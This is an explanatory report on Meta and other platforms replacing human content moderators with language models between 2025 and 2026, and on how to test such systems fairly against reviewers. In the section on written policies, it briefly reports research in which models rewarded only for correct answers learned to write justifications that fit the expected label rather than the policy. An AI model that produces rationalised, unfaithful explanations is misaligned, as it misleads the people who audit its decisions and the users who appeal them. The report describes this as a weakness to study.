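# Replacing Human Content Moderators with AI: Testing, Staged Deployment, Human Review and Audit

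## How content moderation decisions are made and what automation replaces

Content moderation means deciding which posts, advertisements and accounts an online platform will allow, and acting against those that break its rules. Companies such as Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, write their own rules. Software scans what users upload, and human reviewers, employed directly or through contractors, judge the cases that the software leaves open. Software already makes most of the decisions, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, by the Oversight Board, a body of human rights experts that examines how Meta applies its rules. Automated enforcement is when software acts on a post or an account without a person deciding that case.

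For years, platforms sent ambiguous cases to human reviewers because their software handled context badly. Large language models can apply a written rule to a post, and companies including Meta now use them to make decisions that reviewers used to make. Meta began testing such systems in 2025. How much moderation changes depends on which part of the process the models take over.

### One post, from upload to appeal

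Suppose a user posts a photograph of a neighbour with the caption "someone should teach him a lesson". As the post goes up, software compares the image with pictures the platform has already banned and estimates how likely the post is to break particular rules. Meta says most cases are simple. For the rest, Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that the system may remove a post when it rates a violation as nearly certain, and otherwise ranks the post for people to review. The caption could be a threat or a joke, so the post stays up for now, and the neighbour reports it.

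When someone reports a post, software settles the report without human review if it can analyse the post. Other reports join a queue, which Meta orders by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Software also matches the post to a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge, as Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains. A threat that the software ranks too low may sit unread while people share it.

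The reviewer compares the post with the rules and leaves it up, removes it or passes it to a specialist team. Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying as a typical hard case, because the meaning of an insult often depends on how two people know each other. Reviewers may leave little record of their reasoning. When two reviewers removed a post that the rules allowed as reporting, Meta could not explain the mistake to the Oversight Board because it did not require reviewers to record their reasons beyond classifying the post.

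If the reviewer removes the post, the violation also goes on the user's record. After enough violations, the platform restricts the user's posting and eventually disables the account. The user can appeal to have the decision reviewed again. If an appeal for a suspended Instagram account fails, the ban is permanent.

### The separate jobs of reviewers

Deciding cases is the reviewers' most visible job, and a platform can automate it while people keep doing the others, or the reverse.

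Reviewers also produce the examples that moderation software learns from. Meta uses their everyday decisions for training, but expert labels take much longer to produce. According to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), Meta's policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend about two months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Getting a few thousand good labels usually takes several months. The team found that a newer method, which trains models by rewarding correct answers, often did as well with a few hundred examples as ordinary training did with tens of thousands.

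Somebody must also judge a sample of content again to measure how often the process goes wrong. These second judgments serve as reference labels, the answers that count as correct, but they are not fully reliable. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) show views of adult nudity on Instagram apparently rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of all views in late 2025. Meta attributed the rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow that altered how people labelled the samples.

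Language models are now also taking over the labelling used to measure how much content violates policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model at Pinterest cut labelling time about fifteenfold and cost more than tenfold. Subject experts still label the test set that the model must pass, and people check a random sample of its daily output. Those checks matter most where a platform automates both enforcement and measurement. If both models misapply a rule in the same way, the measurement will count their shared mistakes as correct decisions. Pinterest reduces this risk, but does not eliminate it, by keeping its labelling model separate from its enforcement models.

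Moderation also includes deciding appeals. Under Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Users who lost accounts in 2025 suspected that software was handling their appeals, and Meta did not comment on that claim to the BBC.

The last job is handling emergencies, where a small staff can do a lot of good. In a letter to US Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) wrote that it alerts emergency services when it believes someone faces imminent harm. In 2024 it also received more than 9,000 emergency requests from US authorities and resolved them in 67 minutes on average.

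### From a score to a written policy

The earliest moderation software looked for banned words and exact copies of banned images, and users evaded it with small alterations. Platforms then moved to classifiers, models that learn from thousands of posts that people have already labelled. For each new post a classifier produces a score, roughly the probability that the post breaks a rule. The platform chooses a threshold, and the software acts when

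P(violation | post) ≥ threshold.

The classifier learns the rule only from labelled examples, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, so changing the policy means collecting new examples and retraining.

A language model takes the written policy and a post, and returns a decision with reasons. Staff change the rule by editing the policy text. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a study from Spotify, describes a drawback of this approach. The platform loses the thousands of human labels that reduced the effect of one person's misreading of a rule, so the prompt, the text that instructs the model, must convey the rule's full meaning.

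One test measured how much a policy's wording matters, using GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 requests for music playlists. A version of the policy with altered punctuation reached 78.90% accuracy and a more concise version reached 78.97%, but the two produced different decisions on some of the same requests. Average accuracy therefore doesn't show that a change as small as a comma can determine whether a user's request is refused. *Case as Judge* (November 2026) still treats this weakness as a reason to look for alternatives, and proposes deciding each new post by a vote among similar past cases.

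Moderation with language models still uses scores and thresholds. Liu and colleagues, for example, take a probability from the model and apply a threshold to it. They found that these probabilities cluster near zero and one, because the model's written reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model states it. This makes it hard to set a threshold that separates reliable decisions from doubtful ones. On one of their tasks, a model held to 90% precision (nine in ten of its flags correct) found only 5% of the violations. When the prompt made the model give a first answer, work through narrower questions and then answer again, it found 59%.

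A model's written reasons may not show how it reached its decision. When the same researchers rewarded a model only for the right final answer, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Models also learned to write justifications that fitted the expected label but were not based on the policy. Written reasons still give an appellant something to contest, which a score alone does not.

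The older software is still used because it is cheaper to run. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform its models that read a written policy, and that those models were too slow and expensive to run on everything. It used small classifiers to select which material the larger model would read.

### Two kinds of error

Moderation can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful removal, or false positive, is action against content or an account that broke no rule. In one case the Oversight Board examined, a classifier trained to detect nudity removed a Brazilian Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms, although the rules allowed the post and its image included the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. A missed violation, or false negative, is rule-breaking content that stays up. In another Board case, Meta left up a Polish post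 that used a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag and a phrase about "curtains that hang themselves" to urge transgender people towards suicide.

Precision is the share of enforcement actions that were correct. Recall is the share of all violations that the platform found and acted on. The invented figures below show how one system classifies 10,000 posts, 200 of which break the rules, at two thresholds. In this example, every removal happens before anyone sees the post.

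| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct removals | 150 | 100 |
| Wrongful removals | 30 | 5 |
| Missed violations | 50 | 100 |
| Precision | 150 of 180 = 83% | 100 of 105 = 95% |
| Recall | 150 of 200 = 75% | 100 of 200 = 50% |
| Views of violating posts, per 1,000,000 views | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Prevalence | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Raising the threshold increases precision from 83% to 95% but doubles the number of missed violations, because the system acts less often. A company that publishes only its precision could present the second column as progress even though the system has not improved.

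Prevalence, in the last row, is the share of content views that were of violating content, which platforms estimate from a sample. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the metric counts views rather than posts because a violating post may reach nobody or a million people. One missed post that goes viral can therefore count for more than hundreds that few people see.

A reported error rate also depends on whether mistakes are counted as a share of enforcement actions or of all content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta had earlier reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in a quarter of 2025. Both figures can be true because nearly all content is never removed. Even so, a rate of 0.1% would mean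 a hundred million wrongful removals for every hundred billion posts.

In its 2025 figures, Meta reported 90% precision for a quarter when the prevalence of nudity and violent content rose. Social Media Today, a trade publication, concluded that Meta was choosing to let more through, while Meta attributed the rise largely to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples. Precision cannot settle the dispute because it excludes posts that stay up.

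### Where mistakes cost most

A wrongly hidden comment does its author little harm, but losing an account can take away a person's livelihood. The penalty system makes such losses more likely because every wrongful removal counts as a violation, and the Oversight Board warns that automated violations can accumulate fast enough to disable an account. More than 500 people complained to the BBC about account bans. Its 2025 report *Angry, confused and worried about police* includes a Dutch shop owner who lost an account with over 5,000 followers and a man with advanced lung cancer who lost access to his patient support groups during a 12-day ban.

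Some users lost their accounts over alleged child sexual exploitation, an accusation that does damage even if the platform later withdraws it. One former teacher in London spent a month appealing. The BBC understood that a human reviewer had checked his case and upheld the ban. Instagram then reversed the ban and apologised, but later banned him again.

Moderation errors can also reach the police. US platforms report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to investigators. Amazon told Senator Grassley that it had made 1,098,047 such reports in 2025 after scanning data meant for training its AI models. People then reviewed the reports and confirmed 4,376. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted them. Because the material was training data, the reports did not accuse a million customers,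 but they show what can happen when reports are sent before human review. NCMEC also complained in 2026 that millions of platform reports lacked basic information, leaving children unprotected, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). NCMEC later told Grassley that the companies had significantly improved.

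Whether a human reviewer has viewed a file also matters legally. Techdirt explains that US police may open a reported file without a warrant if someone at the platform has already opened it. If software sent the report and nobody viewed the file, police may need a warrant, which can slow an investigation that automation was meant to speed up.

With credible threats of violence or suicide, by contrast, missing a real threat does more harm than raising a false alarm. A false alarm may send an ambulance or a police officer to someone who doesn't need one, but a missed threat can end in a death, which an appeal cannot reverse.

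### The case for automating

No workforce could review everything posted on the largest platforms. Meta counts hundreds of billions of new items on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. At ten seconds each, reviewing just 100 billion of them would take more than half a million full-time reviewers the whole quarter, and Meta has described its review force as numbering in the thousands. Some automation is therefore unavoidable, and the choice is whether to automate the cases that people still handle.

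Another argument for automation is that it can cover more languages. Meta says its newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. For speakers of a language that no reviewer reads, even a mediocre model may be an improvement. However, a system can cover a language without moderating it accurately. The Oversight Board cautions against tests dominated by English, because a good overall score can hide poor results in a language such as Amharic.

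Human reviewers also sometimes disagree with one another. Pinterest found human review unstable enough that, when measuring violations, it required two independent reviewers for each item and a further ruling when they disagreed. On test sets labelled by experts, Dobi and colleagues found their model's accuracy within about 3.2% of the human reviewers'. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), which tested models on content that advertisers might want to avoid, still found professional reviewers more accurate, especially on nuanced cases. It tested models from mid-2025, and the gap may have closed since. A single model with a fixed prompt should vary less than thousands of people do, but it also repeats its mistakes consistently. In late 2025, one bug at Meta briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

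Moderation also harms the people who do it. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) acknowledged that the job can mean looking at disturbing or violent content, and that the company withheld details of who its reviewers were and where they worked because the reviewers faced real danger. When software removes a violent video unaided, no reviewer has to watch it, which is a strong reason to automate even where the software is no more accurate than a person. But Meta describes automation as freeing its reviewers to concentrate on severe and complex content. Fewer people would then do the work, but those who remain could spend more of each day on the worst material.

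## Meta's replacement of human reviewers, 2025 to 2026

In spring 2025 Meta was testing language models on a few of its content rules. By mid-2026 the models had taken over about half of the cases that would otherwise have gone to human reviewers, according to anonymous sources who spoke to the Financial Times. Meta has published its plans and some favourable test results. Most of the other evidence comes from internal documents that journalists obtained and from unnamed employees, so Meta's intentions are much better documented than the effects of the change.

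### Product risk reviews, May 2025

One of the first groups of reviewers that Meta moved to replace assessed new features rather than moderating posts. For years, staff had checked before release whether new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp might invade users' privacy, harm children or help spread misleading or toxic material. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* reported that, according to internal documents, software would soon handle up to 90% of these assessments. A current employee told NPR that the rollout had been growing through April and May.

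Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases, the team gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team then checks its own compliance with those requirements. Previously, a feature could not reach billions of users until a risk assessor approved it. Now a person reviews a project only in some cases, such as when it involves a new kind of risk, and the product team decides whether to ask for that review.

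Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges their teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable and thought automation could cut duplicated work as long as people checked the systems.

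Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents NPR saw showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including risks to young people, AI safety and the spread of violent content. Both accounts can be true if most changes in those areas are minor, but then Meta's method for deciding which changes are low-risk matters a great deal. Meta said in an internal announcement that decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with its headquarters in Ireland.

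These reviews also covered new safety features and important updates to Meta's algorithms. Meta was therefore automating a check on its safety systems shortly before it automated more of its enforcement.

In the same week, Meta reported that language models were starting to outperform people in "select policy areas". Meta was also using the models to remove posts from the review queue when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rule, which left reviewers more time for likely violations. This was a fairly cautious way to begin, because a mistake could wrongly leave a post up but not take one down.

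### What Meta promised

In December 2025, Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would go further, moving to the newer models "over the next few years". Human reviewers would do less of the work that was easy to automate and give more attention to the most sensitive cases. Meta cited one test, in which language models had detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than its existing software or its reviewers.

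On 19 March 2026 Meta set out the conditions for the change. Each model would go through several phases of testing and have to meet accuracy benchmarks, and Meta would compare the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Meta would move to what it called AI-first enforcement only when the technology had "consistently performed better than our existing systems in all of our tests". It did not define AI-first enforcement, but presumably the model decides by default and people handle the exceptions. After launch, staff would keep tracking accuracy and correct the model when its performance changed.

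Taken literally, Meta's promise is demanding. Meta would have to delay a model that did better on nudity in English but worse on threats in Amharic, provided it had tested the model on those threats. The promise covers only what Meta tests, and Meta published neither its list of tests nor the benchmarks. The standard is also relative, so where existing enforcement is poor, a model can pass while making many mistakes.

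In the accompanying announcement, Meta (2026) said the models were suited to tasks like repetitive review of graphic material and enforcement against drug sellers and scammers, who keep changing their methods. People would continue to make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to report a user to the police. Meta also said it would rely less on outside vendors and strengthen its own workforce.

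Those vendors employ many of the people who review posts. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) named the consulting company Accenture as one of them. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* reported that Meta used thousands of contractors worldwide and did not say how many it would cut. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* called for independent oversight whether people or software moderate content.

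### Half of human review requests by June 2026

Three months later, the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests. The plan covered advertisements as well as posts. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, attributes the account to four people familiar with the matter. Meta aimed to have AI handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

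Software already made most enforcement decisions, so half of the human review requests was a much smaller share of all decisions, though these requests probably included many of the difficult cases. To reach the year-end target of nine in ten for a type of content where models had taken half the work, Meta would have had to cut the remaining human reviews by four-fifths in about six months.

Summaries of the article differ on when Meta reached the halfway point. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025. The Chinese summary and the Ukrainian one, Економічна правда's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, say "this year", meaning 2026. The later date is more likely, because in December 2025 Meta was still describing its tests and a future transition, which it would be unlikely to do if the system already handled half the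 work. If 2026 is right, most of the change happened within about six months.

The sources also disagreed with Meta about the reason for the hurry. They told the Financial Times that the change could save billions of dollars a year and help pay for Meta's heavy spending on AI. Meta denied that cost was the motive and said that the models did better work. The models could both save money and do better work, but Meta's motive affects how it would handle a model that was not ready. Meta promised in March that each step would depend on test results, which could conflict with a year-end target. If a model is still failing some of its tests in December, Meta will have to miss the target or break the promise.

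An insider cited by The Decoder said the models still removed harmless posts or "shadow-banned" them (hid them without telling their authors), and thought Meta had too little oversight for such a rapid rollout. heise also reports employees' complaint that Meta lacked adequate measures of how well the models performed. Meta rejected the criticism.

An insider's report that a model removes harmless posts reveals little, since every moderation system and human reviewer does the same. The complaint about measurement is more serious. If that complaint is correct, Meta could not reliably tell whether the models were making more mistakes than the people they replaced, and its favourable figures would also be in doubt.

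It is not clear how close Meta came to the target. In November 2026 it told the Guardian that it had begun "experimenting" with more advanced systems earlier in the year. The published part of that statement includes accuracy figures but not the share of reviews that models now handle.

### The switch from Gemini to Muse Spark

Meta also changed the model it used for automated review while expanding that review, according to the Financial Times. It had been using Google's language model, Gemini, for moderation and user support. By June 2026 it had told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, the first in a series of models from its Superintelligence Labs. Meta's March announcement did not name any model.

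The switch has some advantages for Meta, which no longer depends on a competitor for a basic function and can decide for itself when to update the model. There is also no particular reason to think Muse Spark is the weaker of the two models. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, rated it above Google's models at the time, though that was a general opinion and not about moderation.

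Test results for one model do not carry over to another. Altering punctuation changed some decisions in the Spotify study, and switching models could change many more. Under the March promise, Muse Spark would need to pass the full set of tests before replacing Gemini. Meta has not said whether the model passed them, or which of the two models produced the results it has quoted since June.

### What Meta's test results mean

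Meta says that, on average, its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. In June, Економічна правда described the tests as preliminary and said that Meta had run them since March. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in November Meta gave the Guardian the same two figures and described them as the outcome of its "latest tests". Either the models' performance had stayed the same for five months or Meta was repeating an old result.

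Both numbers are relative to human performance, and Meta has not said how often its reviewers make mistakes. It is also unclear what counts as a mistake. In an invented example, a set of posts contains 1,500 violations. Reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly and 100 wrongly, and miss the other 600 violations. The models find 10% more violations than the reviewers, or 990. The number of posts they wrongly remove depends on what the 13% refers to.

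| What "mistakes" means | Reviewers' mistakes | Models' mistakes | Wrongful removals by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of wrongful removals | 100 | 87 | 87 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 10% | 8.7% | 94 |
| Wrongful removals plus missed violations | 700 | 609 | 99 |

In the third row, nearly all the improvement comes from missing fewer violations, and wrongful removals would fall only from 100 to 99. Meta refers to mistakes made "when enforcing against violating content", which fits the first two rows better but does not rule out the third.

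The size of the test matters as well. If reviewers made 100 mistakes on 1,000 cases and the models made 87 on another 1,000, the gap could easily be due to chance, but it could not be if each had judged 100,000 cases with the same error rates. Meta has not published the number of cases in its test.

Meta also has not said which languages the test covered or published the results for each one. Suppose reviewers are equally accurate in every language. If the models make 20% fewer mistakes than the reviewers in the languages that supply nine-tenths of the test, and 50% more in the rest, they still make 13% fewer mistakes overall. Meta's claim would be true even though speakers of the smaller languages would be considerably worse off.

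Meta has not said who supplied the reference labels for the later figures, though it said in March that it compared its models with its most experienced reviewers. heise reports that the models were trained partly on reviewers' decisions on appeals. If similar reviewers also supplied the reference labels, a model could score well by repeating their habits, including their misreadings of the rules.

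The results that Meta published in March were narrower and mostly more impressive:

- A system for catching attempts to steal login details stopped 5,000 a day that no review team had caught before. Without the total number of attempts, or the number of innocent messages it blocked, it is hard to judge how good that is.
- User reports about accounts impersonating the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. This is a useful result, though it measures complaints and does not cover people who are less famous.
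- On adult sexual solicitation, the models caught twice as much violating content as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. This is the most informative of the early results because it covers both missed violations and errors.
- A system that spots fake shopping sites reduced views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7% when Meta tested it more broadly.

Twice as many violations is a far larger gain than the 10% average that Meta later reported. The early tests probably covered areas where the models were unusually strong, so they are a poor guide to how the models handle content such as satire or political insults. The 7% result may be a better guide because it came from a broader test and measured what users saw.

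### Cuts to staff and contractors

The change in moderation coincided with a much larger plan to replace staff across the company. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Reuters, 2026) describes this plan, called Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation, drawing on internal documents and people familiar with it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his senior colleagues drew it up at a retreat in January 2026. AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller teams would oversee it. In planning exercises, executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, with cuts in May and November.

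Meta told Reuters that it had never planned to dismiss 60% of its workforce. The figure applied to particular units and included people who would move to other jobs, according to InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026).

The first round of layoffs went ahead on 20 May. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and reassigned another 7,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Hours earlier, Zuckerberg had called off planning for the November round. Employees were by then in open revolt, and internal data suggested that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were not raising productivity as much as Meta had hoped.

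InternetUA reports that over a year, the number of changes to Meta's internal code rose by 220%, but the number of new or updated features that reached users rose by only 36%. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks increased by 40%, and the time staff spent fixing them increased by 70%.

These numbers describe software engineering and are weak evidence of whether a language model can recognise a threat, but they are relevant because engineers also build, monitor and repair the moderation systems. Gergely reports that infrastructure and product teams lost 20–30% of their engineers to labelling data for AI training, and that some of those people took critical knowledge with them. He links the upheaval to a series of failures, including one on Instagram that let anyone take over an account by asking an AI bot to change its email address. That link is his judgement, and Meta might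 have made the same error with a full staff. However, Meta abandoned the November cuts when the results disappointed and employees objected, so it can change its plans at short notice.

Meta could let contractors go simply by not renewing a vendor's contract, and heise expected them to be the first to lose their jobs.

TikTok made comparable cuts in 2025, but to its own employees. It moved to close a team of about 150 moderators in Berlin and put several hundred jobs at risk in London. The company said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and using more automation. Some of the work went to other offices and to outside contractors, whereas Meta planned to use fewer contractors and strengthen its own staff. Job losses among moderators are therefore a poor measure of how many decisions software has taken over.

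### Employees' accounts in November 2026

The most detailed criticism of Meta's new system comes from employees who spoke to the Guardian in November 2026. They described "skeleton teams" trying to moderate enormous platforms. One said they had repeatedly tried to reach teams about a problem and then learned that Meta had disbanded those teams.

The size of the cuts is uncertain. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams were left with two-thirds or even half of their former staff, while bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs reduced some groups by half or two-thirds. A team of 30 would have 20 or 15 people left by the first account, and 15 or 10 by the second. Both say that some teams lost half their people, which is hard to reconcile with the March plan to strengthen Meta's specialist staff. Meta could have cut some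 teams while expanding others, but it has not published the numbers.

The employees said that the AI systems handled nuance badly, particularly in languages other than English, and often took down posts that broke no rule. Users then found it harder than before to get a mistake corrected. One employee said that even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case. If so, the staff cuts made the models' mistakes more harmful, because a wrongful removal does much less harm if someone corrects it within an hour than if it lasts for weeks.

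Meta disputed this account, saying that everyone on its platforms was subject to the same rules, claims of political bias were baseless and users could appeal. It also repeated its 13% and 10% figures, but these are averages and do not refute the complaint about other languages. The employees offered no error rates, and people in a shrinking department notice its failures more readily than the cases it resolves without trouble. They may also fear for their jobs. Still, staff raised similar complaints in June and in November, and some of those who spoke had first-hand knowledge of the work.

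The one outside count comes from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many a month, according to bdnews24. The rise is consistent with what the employees described, but it could also reflect more people hearing of the group and reporting to it. The count does not show how many of the accounts had broken a rule or whether software made the decisions. Attributing the increase to the new models would require Meta to release separate takedown figures for accounts that people reviewed and accounts that models reviewed over the same months.

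## Testing an AI system against human reviewers before the switch

Meta promises to compare its models with its most experienced reviewers. That comparison can be only as good as the cases Meta includes and the answers it counts as correct. Even if both are sound and the average result is good, the switch could still harm a group of users.

### Building a fair comparison

The platform first draws cases at random from its reviewers' current work, covering every language and rule that the AI system would take over. Public test sets are a poor substitute because a model may have seen them in training, and they usually contain a much larger share of violations than ordinary posts.

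That share has a large effect on the results. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models on a set in which about half the items were harmful. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 9.7% of the harmless items and missed 19.4% of the harmful ones, so about 89% of its flags were correct. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) had trained native speakers label a representative sample of 540,000 tweets from one day in 2022, and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. In 100,000 such tweets, a model with GPT-5.4-mini's error rates would flag about 234 hateful tweets and 9,672 harmless ones, so only 2.4% of its flags would be correct. When Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on their sample, it reached high recall only with very low precision. Violations make up a far larger share of a review queue than of the platform as a whole, so precision there should be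 higher, but measuring how much higher requires testing on cases from the queue.

Next, the AI system and a group of reviewers decide the same cases without seeing each other's decisions. The platform can collect the AI's decisions in a shadow run, in which the AI decides real cases but nobody acts on the results. The reviewers should be ordinary reviewers working at their usual speed with their usual information, because the AI would replace their work. Comparing the AI with the most experienced reviewers is a stricter test, but it does not show whether users would be better or worse off after the switch.

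Experts in the policy then settle the correct answer to each case. They should reach their own view before they see either decision, and should never learn which one came from the AI. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, a test on 1,500 videos, the labels began as the professional reviewers' own decisions, and a senior colleague checked a sample. The reviewers had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.98, and the best models 0.91. One of those models found 98% of the violations, against 97% for the reviewers, but 16% of its flags were wrong, against 2% of theirs. Unless the senior colleague had corrected the reviewer, any model that disagreed with the reviewer was counted as wrong, which probably accounts for some of the gap. The cost difference was clearer, at $974 for the reviewers and between $25 and $459 for the models.

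The last step is to score the mistakes by severity. In a hypothetical test, reviewers make 95 minor mistakes and 5 severe ones, such as missing a credible threat. The AI makes 77 minor mistakes and 10 severe ones, which is 13% fewer in total. But if a severe mistake counts as much as twenty minor ones, the AI scores 277 and the reviewers 195, so the AI does 42% more harm. People can reasonably disagree about this weight, so the platform should choose its weights before the test and report the count of each kind of mistake as well as the total.

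### Why past decisions make poor reference labels

Platforms can use their millions of past reviewer decisions as reference labels, but those labels include the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers got 10% of the test cases wrong, a model that decided every case correctly would score only 90%, because its answers would differ from the labels in those cases. A model that copied all the reviewers' decisions, including the mistakes, would score 100%. Training on the same labels would also teach a model to make those mistakes.

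*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a test that used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for other models. The key made weaker models look better than they were, because it often contained the same wrong answers. It made stronger models look worse, because their correct answers didn't match the key on questions the first model had got wrong.

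Some mistakes in human labels affect particular groups. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes 2019 research on widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on them were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. When the researchers told human labellers a tweet's likely dialect, the labellers were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from the labels.

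Having language models write the labels does not solve this problem. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used language models to label seven datasets and then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers wrongly flagged African American English more often than standard American English. Mentioning the dialect in the prompt made the language models harsher towards it, although mentioning it to human labelers makes them more lenient.

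Test sets labeled by models can also leave out the hard cases. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, kept only the posts on which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all agreed, and then checked the labels himself. The best low-cost models matched 97–99% of those labels. This is strong evidence that a cheap model can replace an expensive one on such posts, but much weaker evidence that it can replace a human reviewer, who also has to judge posts the three models would have disagreed on.

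Experts also disagree. *The Gray Area* (2026) examines cases that divided Reddit's volunteer moderators and reports that these were harder for models than other cases. Dropping disputed cases from the test would make both the AI and the human reviewers look better than they are, and would remove the cases where human judgment may matter most. It is better to have two or more experts decide each case independently, have a panel settle their disagreements, and report the disputed cases separately. When a rule depends on how a community uses its own words, the experts should include members of that community.

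### Setting the acceptable excess error in advance

Once the platform has the labels, it must decide whether the AI is good enough. The usual significance test checks whether two error rates differ by more than chance would explain. With a small sample, this test often cannot detect even a large difference, so a company could report "no significant difference" simply because it tested too few cases.

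A non-inferiority test, a method common in drug trials, puts the burden of proof on the newcomer. Let d be the AI's error rate minus the reviewers' error rate. Before anyone sees the results, the platform sets a margin, δ, which is the largest excess error it will accept. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval for d, the range of differences that the data reasonably allow, and launches only if

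upper limit of the interval for d < δ.

Because both sides decide the same n cases, only the cases that one side alone got wrong affect d. If the AI alone was wrong in b cases and the reviewers alone in c cases, then

d = (b − c) / n,

and the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of d, where the standard error is roughly √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. The invented results below have the same error rates but different numbers of cases, and the margin is two percentage points.

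| | 400 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI wrong | 30 | 750 |
| Only the reviewers wrong | 26 | 650 |
| Both wrong | 14 | 350 |
| Reviewers' error rate | 10% | 10% |
| AI's error rate | 11% | 11% |
| 95% interval for d, in points | −2.7 to +4.7 | +0.3 to +1.7 |
| Passes with a margin of 2 points | No | Yes |

In the small test the difference is not significant, but the AI fails because it could be almost five points worse than the reviewers. In the large test the AI is clearly worse but passes, because the platform decided beforehand to accept an AI up to two points worse in exchange for the benefits of automation. Choosing this margin is a value judgment, and a company that chooses it after seeing the results can always pick one its model meets. For decisions that can ruin someone's life, such as disabling an account over alleged child exploitation, the margin could be zero,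 which would require the AI to be better than the reviewers. Meta's promise to wait until its models outperform existing systems amounts to a margin of zero for every kind of decision.

The formula also lets experts estimate d by settling only the cases on which the AI and the reviewers disagreed. They should still check a sample of the cases on which the two agreed, because otherwise they won't find the mistakes that both made.

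A platform also needs an absolute minimum standard, because the existing process may be so poor that matching it is not enough. When Tonneau and colleagues checked their sample again after five months, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, a rate only slightly higher than for non-hateful tweets.

Researchers have designed similar tests for work where nobody knows the correct answers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares a model with each human labeller in turn, allowing the model to do slightly worse because it is cheaper. The test supports replacing the labellers if the model passes at least half of these comparisons. It requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens in a large operation.

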